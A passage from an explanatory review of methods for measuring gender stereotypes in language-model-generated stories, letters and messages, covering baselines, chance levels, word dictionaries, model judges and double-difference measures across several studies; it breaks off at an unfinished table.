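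The average also hides large differences between models. "Overbearing" matched the key in 84% of GPT-4o mini's stories but 40% of R1-70B's, and "emotionally suppressed" matched it in 89% of GPT-4o's but 47% of R1-70B's.

### Combining attributes and changing the tone

When a prompt named two attributes linked to the same gender, the stories shifted further toward that gender than when it named only one. When it named one attribute linked to each gender, the effects largely canceled out. Stories with six attributes followed the same pattern. Even with 83,214 stories, the evidence for this is limited, because most of the possible sets of six never appeared. The list allows 376,740 such sets, before removing contradictory ones.

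Masoudian and colleagues also labeled each attribute as positive, negative or neutral in tone and compared prompts in which all attributes had the same tone. With negative attributes, the average shift was −0.32 for female attributes and +0.25 for male ones. With neutral attributes, it was −0.45 and +0.10. With positive attributes, even the male ones shifted the stories towards women, by 0.10 on average, and R1-7B was the only model that was an exception. The researchers connect this with the "women are wonderful" effect.

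The experiment cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of the traits themselves. Only three male attributes are positive: leadership, strategic thinking and assertiveness. Two of these have doubtful entries in the key, and the third is the one that most clearly went against its stereotype. If the models don't associate these three traits with men, they could produce the same result without any general preference for women in pleasant stories.

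A test with a different task gives better evidence that models can favor women. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 personal conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each conflict with all four combinations of gender for the person asking and the other person, then had four models judge who was at fault. Changing a gender altered only 5 to 19% of the verdicts, but 64 to 73% of those changes favored women. The other person's gender had the larger effect. The odds that a model blamed the person asking were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman instead of a man.

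These results make the explanation for the stories more plausible but don't confirm it, since a model may judge women leniently without making them the main characters of cheerful stories.

### The chance level for a single attribute

Masoudian and colleagues compared their agreement scores with 50%, which they treat as the score expected from random alignment. For a single attribute, 50% is the right chance level only if half of the baseline stories have a gender gap above the baseline average, and there is no reason to expect that.

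Suppose every GPT-4o story contained only one gender, with 71.6% of baseline stories all male and 28.4% all female. The average gender gap would be 0.716 − 0.284 = 0.432, the same as the published figure. Stories about an attribute that has no effect would have the same mix. Each all-male story would have a gap shift of 1 − 0.432 = +0.568, and each all-female story would have one of −1 − 0.432 = −1.432, so the rule would count 71.6% of the stories as shifting towards men. The same stories would score 71.6% if the key links the attribute to men and 28.4% if it links the attribute to women.

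Subtracting the baseline is supposed to remove the effect of the model's default gender preference. In this example it changes nothing, because an all-male story is above the baseline average and an all-female story is below it, wherever that average lies. With a baseline of +0.432, the subtraction changes the direction only for stories whose own gap is between 0 and +0.432, like the one about Tom. The order of the steps causes the problem. In the tidiness example, the researcher averaged the gaps of all stories before looking at the direction, so an attribute with no effect would have an average shift of zero, apart from random variation.

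With chance levels of 71.6% and 28.4%, some of GPT-4o's results would change meaning. Its 63% for logic would be nine points below chance, although it looks like agreement with the male stereotype, and its 38% for "indecisive" would be ten points above chance rather than the disagreement with the female stereotype it looks like.

The true chance levels are probably less extreme, because many stories contain both genders. GPT-4o's agreement scores imply that just over half of its stories about gendered attributes had a gap above the baseline average. If each of these stories had only one gender, their average gap would be around +0.05, far below the published +0.283 for one-attribute stories. Stories with both genders must account for the difference, and they can change the chance level. If 50% of the baseline stories were all male, 43.2% had equal numbers of male and female words and 6.8%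 were all female, the average gap would still be 0.432, but half of the stories would be above it, so the chance level would be 50%.

A researcher therefore can't work out the chance level from the average gap alone and has to count the baseline stories above and below the average, which is possible here because the stories are public. An error in the chance level matters less for the overall score because the key has twelve attributes for each gender. Chance levels that are too high for men and too low for women average about 50% if both sets of attributes have about the same number of stories.

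### The words "about humans"

The attribute prompts asked for a story about humans, but the baseline prompt did not. A gap shift in StereoBias-Stories therefore combines the effect of the attribute with the effect of asking for humans.

The requirement could matter a lot, because children's stories are often about animals and models tend to make animals male. *Neutrality Bites* had six models continue a story about a talking animal, such as a bear or a rabbit, whose gender the prompt didn't mention. In the 23,800 continuations, 40.6% of the animals were male, 2.2% were female, and the rest had no gendered pronoun. GPT-4o's figures were 40.2% male and 2.8% female. Among the gendered animals, its gender gap is (40.2 − 2.8) ÷ 43.0 = +0.87, about twice its baseline average in StereoBias-Stories.

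Excluding animals could explain the entire drop in GPT-4o's average gap, from +0.432 in the baseline to +0.283 with one attribute. Suppose a quarter of the baseline stories were about animals and had a gap of +0.87, while the stories about humans had a gap of +0.283. The baseline average would then be 0.25 × 0.87 + 0.75 × 0.283 = 0.43, and the attributes would have contributed nothing to the drop on average. Counting the animal stories in the baseline would show whether a quarter is realistic. The +0.87 is only a rough guide, since it comes from continuations of up to three sentences.

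This flaw weakens the finding that naming attributes, whatever their stereotype, reduces the male lean. It also affects agreement with the key, because if the words "about humans" shift stories towards women, they raise the scores of female attributes and lower those of male ones. They could also explain why positive male attributes appeared to shift stories towards women. Comparisons between attributes are safer, because every attribute prompt contains the same words. For example, the wording of the baseline cannot explain why reckless characters were male more often than caring ones.

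Other experiments confirm that small changes in wording can alter the gender in a model's text. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six models short prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair. Adding an instruction or a mention of gender changed the preferred pronoun in roughly half of the cases, usually making "he" less likely and "they" more likely. Gao and Kreiss also reworded the prompts of two published bias tests to emphasize gender, which shifted the measured bias and sometimes reversed it. Asking for a story about humans is a weaker hint than mentioning gender, so the effect in StereoBias-Stories may be smaller. Whatever the size of the effect, the baseline prompt should also ask for a story about humans, so that it differs from the others only in the attribute.

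Even a well-matched baseline applies to only one kind of task. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation, 75 times for each of 106 occupations. Women typically made up between 65% and more than 80% of the main characters. The ten models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which both leaned male in StereoBias-Stories. When occupations were ranked by their share of female characters, the order still followed stereotypes, and it matched people's ratings of how male each job seems more closely than it matched American employment figures.

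A model's default gender preference can also change between direct answers and stories. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that eight models' direct answers about everyday tasks broadly followed human surveys, but their stories shifted towards men on 15 of 22 tasks. For cooking, the average score went from +1.16 (female side) to −0.94 (male side). The default therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so researchers cannot reuse a baseline from one study in another.

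### Who has the trait

Psychological findings on stereotypes concern the person who has a trait, but counting gendered words in a whole story measures how much each gender appears when the trait is somewhere in the story. A story about a caring father and his three daughters may contain more female words than male ones, and the rule would count it as evidence that caring is female. In one of the published stories, which R1-7B wrote for "gossiping", a little girl and her big brother both gossip by sharing a secret, but the gap depends on how often the text mentions each of them.

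Masoudian and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to know how attributes affect the presence of women and men in the story as a whole. They acknowledge that it cannot identify, for example, the gender of the aggressor. The measure is reasonable for their question, but it adds errors to a comparison with psychological findings. These errors may not cancel out over many stories, because aggressive characters usually have victims and caring characters have people to care for, so the other people in a story are not a random mix.

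An earlier study, *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024), avoided both this problem and the mismatched baseline. It tested four models widely used at the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers wrote 100 different prompts for a 100-word story about a doctor, surgeon or nurse and collected 6,000 baseline stories. They then collected another 43,200 stories by inserting a single word or phrase before the profession in the same prompts, such as "a humble nurse". The inserted words covered five broad personality dimensions and seniority. Three language models identified the professional's pronoun, ignoring other characters. The researchers checked 1,000 of the results by hand and found no errors.

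Depending on the model, women made up 50% to 84% of doctors in the baseline, 36% to 80% of surgeons, and at least 98% of nurses. Spillner's *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* found a similar pattern in text from ChatGPT, where nearly all characters in typically female jobs were women, as were many of the doctors.

Some traits reversed this lean. When the doctor or surgeon was arrogant, impolite or unempathetic, fewer than 12% of the characters were women in every model. For GPT-4's surgeons, 80% of whom were women in the baseline, the gender gap went from −0.60 to above +0.76. A shift this large is strong evidence of an association between trait and gender, because the prompts were otherwise identical and the pronoun referred to the character with the trait.

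Doctors and surgeons described as "incompetent" or "unimaginative" were also overwhelmingly men, except for GPT-4's incompetent doctors, 31% of whom were women. The traditional stereotype that men are more competent would predict the opposite. These results fit better with an association between men and unflattering descriptions, which could also explain part of the high agreement for negative male attributes in StereoBias-Stories.

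For nurses, no trait made a significant difference, and at least 92% were women whatever the prompt. Under the story-by-story rule, the chance level for nurses can be far from 50%. In GPT-4's baseline stories, 98% of nurses are women, so the average gap is −0.96, and every story about a female nurse falls just below it. A trait with no effect would therefore score 98% if the key linked it to women and 2% if the key linked it to men.

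A more recent project identifies the gender of the main character and needs no separate baseline prompt. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as occupation or religion, and three language models then extracted the others from the story. The researchers compared stories from the same template using a ratio called lift. For administrative jobs and women, it is

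lift = share of women among main characters with administrative jobs ÷ share of women among all main characters in the comparison

They kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Since all stories come from the same template, differences in wording such as "about humans" cannot distort the comparison. Their characteristics are mostly social categories rather than personality traits, but the same calculation would work for "caring" or "reckless". The threshold would need to change, however, because a strong default preference for one gender limits that gender's lift. If 60% of all main characters were women, the lift for women could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67, so even a trait that always produced a woman would fall short of 2.

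## Scoring the traits a text uses when the gender is given

A researcher can also specify the gender and measure the traits in the text, using two prompts that differ only in gender. This needs no separate baseline, because a model's habit of using many agentic words, for example, will show up in both sets of texts. Traits are harder to detect than gender, however. A program can find "he" or "mother" with few errors, but a text can show that someone is brave without using the word "brave" or any synonym.

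A prompt may give the gender of the person described in a recommendation letter, the speaker in a job interview answer, or the child listening to a bedtime story, who may not be the hero. Letters are the closest match for psychological findings because they describe the traits of the person whose gender is given.

### Finding traits in a text

Many researchers use dictionaries, which are lists of words for each trait. A program counts the matches and divides the count by the length of the text. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a widely used program with more than 100 such lists. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude answer interview questions for applicants who differed only in name and pronouns. Men's answers contained more language about achievement and power, and women's contained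 more about emotions and other people. The pattern was much the same when the question asked about weaknesses. The researchers had to read the answers to learn that this was because the models had described strengths instead.

Negation is a common source of error. In "Maya was not brave enough to speak", a simple program counts "brave" as evidence of bravery. Muthukumarana and colleagues, whose study of bedtime stories is the largest test of this kind described here, discard negated words. Their program checks for negation in the grammar of the sentence and in a window of three tokens. It doesn't count a negated word as its opposite, so "Maya was not afraid" provides no evidence of courage. A program that checks only for words like "not" would still count "courage" as evidence of bravery in "Maya lacked the courage to speak".

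A trait word may also describe someone other than the main character. In a story about a daughter, "The fearless captain carried the sleeping girl home" adds the agentic word "fearless", although it describes the captain. Muthukumarana and colleagues count words for all characters together, so their results describe the language of the whole story rather than its main character.

Dictionaries also miss many words. Ostrow and Lopez asked people and three models for keywords describing seven social groups, including women and men (*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, 2025). The warmth and competence categories of an established dictionary covered only 45% of the distinct words. Even a complete dictionary could mislead, because English sometimes has different words for the same quality in women and men. When Soundararajan and Delany asked Llama 2 13B to describe a man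 as "pretty", it wrote "handsome" instead (*Investigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models Through Text Generation*). Counting masculine and feminine adjectives would show a difference even though the compliment is the same.

Word embeddings can help score some of the words missing from the dictionary. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. For each missing word, Ostrow and Lopez measured the similarity between its vector and the average vector of eleven warmth words, then did the same for competence. They counted a word as warm or competent if the similarity was above 0.55, the threshold whose results agreed best with the dictionary.

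One weakness of this method is that opposites such as "warm" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors may be close together. A researcher can reduce the problem by using an axis that runs from cold words to warm ones:

position of a word = similarity(word vector, average warm vector − average cold vector)

A positive position means the word is nearer the warm end. An axis still places each word separately, so the "not warm" and fearless captain examples remain problems. In Ostrow and Lopez's experiment, the scores for stories and free descriptions matched a human survey less consistently than the models' direct answers did. The models may have behaved differently in free text, or the method may have measured their behavior less accurately there.

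A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labeled, then labels each new sentence as a whole. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, had ChatGPT write an agentic and a communal version of sentences from biographies, and two people checked the labels. A classifier trained on these sentences labeled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 46.65% for word matching.

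Neither figure is a good guide to performance on real text. Of the 373 test sentences, 174 were communal, which is exactly 46.65%, and the other published accuracy measures also fit a method that labeled every sentence communal. The word lists probably matched too few words in single sentences to separate the two kinds, but they could still detect a difference across thousands of letters. The trained classifier had an easy test because ChatGPT had written the sentences to be agentic or communal, and the researchers had removed ambiguous ones. Real letters contain many sentences like "She joined the firm in 2015", which a classifier with only two labels must still classify as agentic or communal.

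Classifiers can also learn to rate a particular person in a sentence. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, collected human ratings for 1,633 sentence-target pairs. If a post praised one politician and attacked another, the two were rated separately. One post called Hillary Clinton a lying, conniving cheat, and raters gave her the lowest score for trust but a slightly positive one for competence. A program that only measured whether the post was positive or negative would have missed the difference between those two scores.

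Competence was the hardest quality to rate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between raters was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence. Automatic methods were also less accurate for competence than for trust. When Ayesh and colleagues used them to sort targets into low, neutral and high, a trained classifier was right 79% of the time for trust and 74% for competence. GPT-4o, which received only instructions, was right 86% of the time for trust and 63% for competence.

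A language model used in this way is called a model judge. It can account for negation and context, but it also makes mistakes. Adding example ratings to the instructions often made the judges worse, partly because they then took sarcasm literally. Human readers are the usual standard for checking the other methods, but they are slow and may hold the stereotypes under study. For instance, a reader might see the same act as bolder in a boy than in a girl. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral words before readers rate the text would reduce this risk.

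### The log-rate ratio

Once a program has counted the trait words, the researcher needs a measure of how much the two sets of texts differ. Muthukumarana and colleagues use the log-rate ratio. The rate is the number of matches per 1,000 words, and

log-rate ratio = ln(rate in stories for sons ÷ rate in stories for daughters)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Zero means equal rates, and a positive value means that the words are more common in stories for sons. The logarithm treats both directions alike: a doubling gives +0.69 and a halving −0.69.

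Across all models, agency words appeared 32.14 times per 1,000 words in stories for daughters and 34.88 times in stories for sons. The rates for communion words were 49.33 and 46.00. This gives

agency: ln(34.88 ÷ 32.14) = +0.082

communion: ln(46.00 ÷ 49.33) = −0.070

contrast: 0.082 − (−0.070) = +0.152

The contrast combines the two stereotypes in one number. Reversing the logarithm gives e^0.152 = 1.16, so sons' stories had about 16% more agency words for every communion word.

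Some models and settings produced fewer usable stories than others, which could distort these totals. The researchers therefore also compared stories for sons and daughters within the same model, narrator and country. The results barely changed, at +0.082 for agency, −0.069 for communion and +0.151 for the contrast. In percentages, stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words.

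These differences are small in any one story. At 150 words, a son's story would have about 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words than a daughter's. Both kinds of word appeared in more than 98% of stories for either gender, so the models changed the emphasis but rarely left out either quality.

### The bedtime-story study

Muthukumarana and colleagues published their study in November 2026. They planned 67,200 stories, with five rounds for every combination of model, country, narrator and gender, and had 62,873 left after removing refusals, failed requests and very short texts. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Claude families, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every prompt asked for a complete story of 100 to 200 words and gave no information about the child's interests or character.

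The researchers also counted words for qualities narrower than agency and communion. The table gives matches per 1,000 words and the change after comparing texts with the same model, narrator and country.

| Word category | Daughters | Sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
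| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The broad category of communal qualities hides a difference between sociability and morality. Words for sociability were rarer in sons' stories, but words for moral behavior were more common, and words for immoral behavior were 19% more common. The result for ability doesn't fit current American stereotypes, since most poll respondents who see a difference in competence choose women. The large percentage for career comes from a list of only eight words, which appeared so rarely that three models never used any of them.

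The contrast between agency and communion was positive in all 15 models that produced enough stories, although for Mistral 7B it was too small to distinguish from zero. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.402, which means about 49% more agency words for every communion word in sons' stories. Two models with similar contrasts reached them by different routes:

| Model | Agency | Communion | Contrast |
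|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.009 | −0.066 | +0.075 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.096 | +0.002 | +0.094 |

The contrast alone does not show whether a model's stories for sons and daughters differ in agency or in communion. GPT-4.1 used about 6% fewer communion words for sons than for daughters, and almost the same number of agency words for both. Gemma 3 12B used about 10% more agency words for sons, and almost the same number of communion words for both. Writing more adventurous stories for daughters would correct Gemma's difference, whereas GPT-4.1 would have to write warmer stories for sons.

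The direction was the same for all 12 narrators and, with the models combined, for all 35 countries. The size varied considerably by country, with the log-rate ratio for agency ranging from 0.004 when the prompt mentioned the Philippines to 0.152 when it mentioned Iran. Some individual models reversed the pattern for some countries. The narrator's gender made little difference to agency and communion but more to sociability. Sociability words were 11% rarer for sons when a woman told the story and 18% rarer when a man did.

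The researchers also looked for a cause inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They examined its activations, the numbers a model calculates while processing a prompt. A simple program could tell from these whether the child was a son or a daughter with at least 99.75% accuracy. The researchers then replaced activations from a "son" prompt with those from a "daughter" prompt, and vice versa. This did not reliably affect agency or communion words more than random changes of the same size did. They made the replacement at only one position in the prompt and in three of the model's 28 layers, so the information may still affect the story through other positions or layers.

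### Do the word counts match what readers see?

To check the dictionaries, three people read 50 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story for a daughter and one for a son, both from the same model, narrator and country. For each of five qualities, the readers marked which story emphasized it more, on a scale from −2 to +2. They agreed well on agency, communion, ability and family, scoring 0.76 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. All three were young Sinhala speakers with a background in engineering, so readers with other backgrounds might agree less.

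Muthukumarana and colleagues then compared the readers' typical scores with the differences in word counts. The correlation was 0.672 for communion, so the story with more communion words was usually the one readers found warmer. It was only 0.249 for agency, 0.120 for family emphasis and 0.044 for ability, and none of these three was clearly different from zero. The correlation for the combined contrast was 0.492. The researchers could not check work and career this way because the dictionary found only two matches.

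Part of the weak result for agency may be due to chance. A story of 150 words has only about five agency words, so a comparison of two single stories is noisy, though the noise would shrink over thousands of stories. But communion has only about seven words per story and still matched the readers well. A likelier explanation is that stories often show agency through the plot. A girl who builds a raft and crosses the river is taking the initiative, even if the text never uses a word like "determined".

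The study therefore gives good evidence that the models write less warmly for sons. It also shows that they use more agency words for sons, but not that the characters in those stories act more boldly or independently.

Even a recent model can be a poor substitute for readers when judging single pairs of stories. The researchers gave the same 50 pairs and instructions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its agreement with the readers, corrected for chance, was between 0.18 and 0.36 for the four qualities with enough data.

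### Recommendation letters

Earlier studies used recommendation letters, for which researchers already knew a good deal about human bias. Reviews of letters in academic medicine had found more agentic and achievement-oriented language for men and more communal language for women. Other studies had found that letters for women contained more mentions of personal life and more faint praise, such as "She can do the job".

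Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, first had ChatGPT write 120 letters, giving it only a name, gender, age and occupation for each. The odds of an agentic word were 1.18 times as high in letters for men as in letters for women, and the odds of a communal word were 0.91 times as high. With so few letters, this was only a preliminary test.

The main experiment used biographies from Wikipedia, with a male and a female version of each. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters from these, and the open model Alpaca wrote 4,228. For both models, a classifier labeled a larger share of sentences as agentic in the letters about men. ChatGPT's test statistic was 10.47, which is large partly because the statistic grows with the number of letters. If half of the letters were about women, it corresponds to a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, which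 most researchers would call small.

The classifier adds some uncertainty, since it was right only 66% of the time on Wan and Chang's later test. Random errors would make a real difference look smaller. But if the classifier had learned to treat "she" as a sign of communal language, it could have produced a difference where none existed. Running it again on the same letters with the pronouns swapped would test for this.

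*What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) used LIWC instead. Research assistants collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT-3.5, each in a new session. The main part of the study used the 100 most popular male and 100 most popular female names in the United States over the past century, with six prompts that never mentioned gender. The table shows which names received significantly more agentic and communal words.

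| Purpose of the letter | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
| Research position | No difference | No difference |
| Research position in Colorado | No difference | No difference |
| Early career award | More for men | No difference |
| Biological scientist achievement award | More for women | More for women |
| Kind colleague award | More for men | More for women |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award | More for women | More for women |

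ChatGPT reproduced the communal side of the human bias in half of the prompts and never reversed it. Women's letters also had more references to people, such as "friend" or "family", in five of the six prompts. ChatGPT was much less consistent on the agentic side, following the human pattern in two prompts and reversing it in two others. Tentative wording, which can signal doubt about a candidate, was rarer for women in both of the longer award prompts, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The researchers couldn't analyze emotional tone as planned because nearly every letter was as positive as the scale allowed.

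The most consistent difference was in "clout", a LIWC score meant to capture the language of confident, high-status speakers. It was higher in women's letters for five prompts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a paternalistic tone in writing about women. But the formula for clout adds points for social words, which were more common in women's letters, and this may be a simpler explanation. A researcher who took the score's name literally might have counted the result as evidence against the stereotype.

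The reversals make it risky to rely on one prompt. A study that used only the early career award would have found the traditional agentic stereotype, while one that used only the biological scientist award would have found the opposite. Averaging over many prompts gives a steadier result. Wan and Chang used 5,400 prompts for biographies, professor reviews and letters, and the three models they tested (ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3) described men more agentically than women in all three kinds of text.

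For each gender, the researchers subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. In ChatGPT's letters, the result was 9.33 points higher for men. Because the two percentages add up to 100, the share of agentic sentences was only about 4.7 percentage points higher in men's letters. Prompt wording had a large effect here too. When they asked ChatGPT to avoid bias in its professor reviews, the difference for White professors went from 5.56 points in favor of men to 16.84 in favor of women.

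### Persuasive messages

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, January 2026) relied on a model judge and tested it more thoroughly. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Half of the 300 prompts asked for a personal message, such as one persuading a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and half asked for a political argument. Each prompt had two versions, one for a "female" and one for a "male" recipient or audience.

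GPT-4o compared the two texts on 19 qualities, including agentic, communal, direct and polite, with scores from −3 to +3. Model judges may favor whichever text comes first, so the researchers had it score each pair twice, with the order swapped:

score = (score in the first order − score in the swapped order) ÷ 2

Suppose one text should score +1, but the judge always gives the first text an extra point. The judge scores the pair +2 in one order and 0 in the other, and the formula returns (2 − 0) ÷ 2 = +1.

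All the models followed a stereotypical pattern. Texts for women tended to be more communal, affectionate, polite and emotional, while texts for men were more agentic and direct and appealed more to logic. The results for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 cover only the messages, because these models refused many of the requests for arguments. GPT-5 mini's messages showed similar differences in 15 other languages.

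The researchers checked the judge on the texts from Llama 3.3 70B. A second judge from another company ranked the 19 average differences in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Replacing words such as "woman" with neutral ones left the results almost unchanged (0.99 for both), so explicit mentions of gender do not alone explain the judge's scores. Human readers also more often picked the texts for women as warmer and the texts for men as more agentic.

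These checks look far better than the result for GPT-6 Astra on the bedtime stories, but Pauli and colleagues compared averages over about 150 pairs, whereas Muthukumarana and colleagues compared verdicts on single pairs. A judge that is often wrong about single pairs can still produce a reliable average, as long as its errors don't favor one gender.

The prompts are a weaker point because few people would write "my female coworker" or "my male sibling" in a request, and the unusual phrase draws attention to gender. Gao and Kreiss found that such cues alone can change how a model writes about gender, so the differences might be smaller if the prompts used "my sister" or a name.

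The messages also differ from letters in that their traits reflect an assumption about what would persuade a man or a woman. When Llama 3.3 invited a brother to learn a language, it mentioned careers and a challenge, while its invitation to a sister offered quality time together. Neither text described the sibling as ambitious or caring, so a reference key built from beliefs about people's traits covers this assumption only indirectly.

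## Separating a stereotype from a general preference for one gender

A model that writes mostly about men will make most of its brave characters men, and most of its cowardly characters too. The brave characters alone can't show whether the model associates bravery with men or has a default gender preference. Subtracting a baseline removes the default only if the baseline prompt differs from the others in nothing but the attribute, and in StereoBias-Stories it differed in other ways too. Comparing a trait with its opposite avoids this problem.

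### A difference between differences

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a brave person and 100 about a cowardly one, with these main characters (the numbers are invented):

| | Brave | Cowardly |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 60 |
| Women | 20 | 40 |
| Gender gap | +0.60 | +0.20 |

Men are the majority in both columns, so the model has a male default. The stereotype is the amount by which the two gaps differ:

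double difference = gap for "brave" − gap for "cowardly" = (0.80 − 0.20) − (0.60 − 0.40) = +0.40

A positive result means the model links bravery to men more than it links cowardice to them. If 80 of the cowardly characters had also been men, the double difference would be zero, even though four out of five characters were male. Subtracting a baseline from both gaps would not change the result, so the researcher doesn't need one. The contrast between agency and communion in the bedtime stories works the same way, with two groups of words instead of two opposite traits.

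The double difference does not show whether the model in the table makes brave characters unusually male, cowardly characters unusually female, or both. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) used word embeddings from more than 630 billion words of web text to compare words for women and men with 178 traits that psychologists had classified as stereotypical of one gender. Words for women were closer to female traits than to male ones by 0.014, on a scale where 1 means identical use. Words for men were closer to male traits by only 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The double difference is therefore 0.016, and nearly all of it comes from the words for women.

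Bailey and colleagues predicted this asymmetry. If people treat men as the default humans, words for men should appear in contexts similar to those of words for any human trait, while words for women should be closer to a narrower set of trait words. In the same web text, general words such as "person" and "humanity" were also closer to words for men than to words for women. A male default and a one-sided stereotype can therefore have the same origin, but researchers have to measure them separately.

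### Boys, girls and mathematics

Stepanova and colleagues apply the double difference to sentence probabilities. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's contradictory preference for "Girls" as both good and bad at math. Each number is the average log probability per token, and numbers closer to zero mean more probable text.

| | Good at math | Bad at math | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 | +0.11 |
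| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 | −0.04 |
| Boys minus girls | −0.33 | −0.48 | +0.15 |

A test that stopped after the first column would have found an association between girls and being good at math. The double difference has the opposite sign:

(−3.15 − (−2.82)) − (−3.26 − (−2.78)) = −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15

After "Boys", the model gives "good" a slightly higher probability than "bad", and after "Girls" a slightly lower one. This weakly matches the traditional stereotype. Because the numbers are logarithms, +0.15 means the odds of "good" over "bad", per token, are e^0.15 = 1.16 times as high after "Boys" as after "Girls".

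The researchers' figure of 17 to 30% for such contradictions comes from nine models and 158 to 194 stereotypes in each language. It isn't specific to gender, because the stereotypes also covered groups such as nationalities and generations. Such a contradiction also doesn't always reverse the conclusion. If the differences had been −0.33 for "good" and −0.10 for "bad", the double difference would have been −0.23, and the first column would have given the right direction.

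The method depends on good opposites. Stepanova and colleagues had language models write them, for example turning "chatter constantly" into "are quiet and reserved". Where possible, they avoided just adding "not", because language models often handle negation badly. Native speakers accepted more than 90% of the opposites in every language.

Wording still affected the results. The researchers wrote each stereotype in several ways, split the versions into two random halves and used each half to rank the stereotypes by strength. The correlation between the two rankings averaged about 0.63. A researcher who used only one wording per trait could therefore easily misjudge which stereotypes are strongest.

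All these results concern the probabilities that models assign to ready-made sentences. A model may assign some probability to "Boys are good at math" without ever writing anything like it in a story, so neither the 17 to 30% nor the result for math predicts what a model will generate. The same arithmetic still applies to generated text, because a default preference for one gender affects both halves of the comparison whether a researcher measures probabilities or counts male and female characters.

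The formula has another advantage for generated text. It is essentially the logarithm of an odds ratio, which is the same whether the calculation starts from the trait or from the gender, provided that both calculations use the same texts. In the table of brave and cowardly characters, the odds that a character is a man are 80:20 for brave characters and 60:40 for cowardly ones, or 4 and 1.5. The odds that a character is brave are 80:60 for men and 20:40 for women, or 1.33 and 0.5. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2.67 in both cases.

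### A masculine default in 30 languages

In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models in English and 29 other European languages and found a strong general preference for one gender. Their test uses first-person sentences that illustrate 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men. "I am emotional" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender in English, so the researchers added "he said" or "she said" and compared the probabilities of the two versions. In Slovak, the sentence itself can be masculine ("Som emotívny") or feminine ("Som emotívna").

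For each stereotype, the researchers calculated an average masculine rate from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the masculine and feminine versions are equally probable. They could not use this rate directly to measure stereotyping, because models tend to favor masculine forms, which are more common in the training text and often take fewer tokens. The researchers corrected for this general preference in several ways.

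The simplest correction is to rank the 16 stereotypes from most to least masculine within each model and language. A default that raises every rate by the same amount doesn't change the order. To measure the strength of a single stereotype, the researchers also estimated the default itself, by averaging the rates of seven female and seven male stereotypes. In their example, this estimate is 0.60 and the rate for "women are neat" is 0.45, so the sentences about neatness lean 0.15 towards women. Finally, they calculated an overall ratio for each model and language:

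overall ratio = average masculine rate for male stereotypes ÷ average masculine rate for female stereotypes

A ratio above 1 means that the model follows the stereotypes on the whole.

In every language, all the models had lower masculine rates for female stereotypes than for male ones. The strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are strong, tough, professional and leaders. Most results were neutral or reversed for three of the 16 stereotypes: that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual. Rowe and colleagues suggest that sentences about sex leaned feminine because texts often sexualize women. Some languages had their own exceptions, such as Slovenian, where weakness was clearly feminine in all three models that the researchers compared in detail.

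Larger models had stronger stereotypes, as measured by the overall ratio, in every model family that the researchers tested in more than one size. In the Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the lean towards the stereotypical gender also grew with size for all stereotypes except the three weak ones. The researchers attribute this to more capable models being better at learning complex patterns in text, such as stereotypes. The ratio also tended to be higher in languages that a model officially supports.

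The ratio doesn't fully remove the default, however. Consider two invented models that are mirror images of each other, one writing mostly about men and the other mostly about women:

| Default | Rate, male stereotypes | Rate, female stereotypes | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
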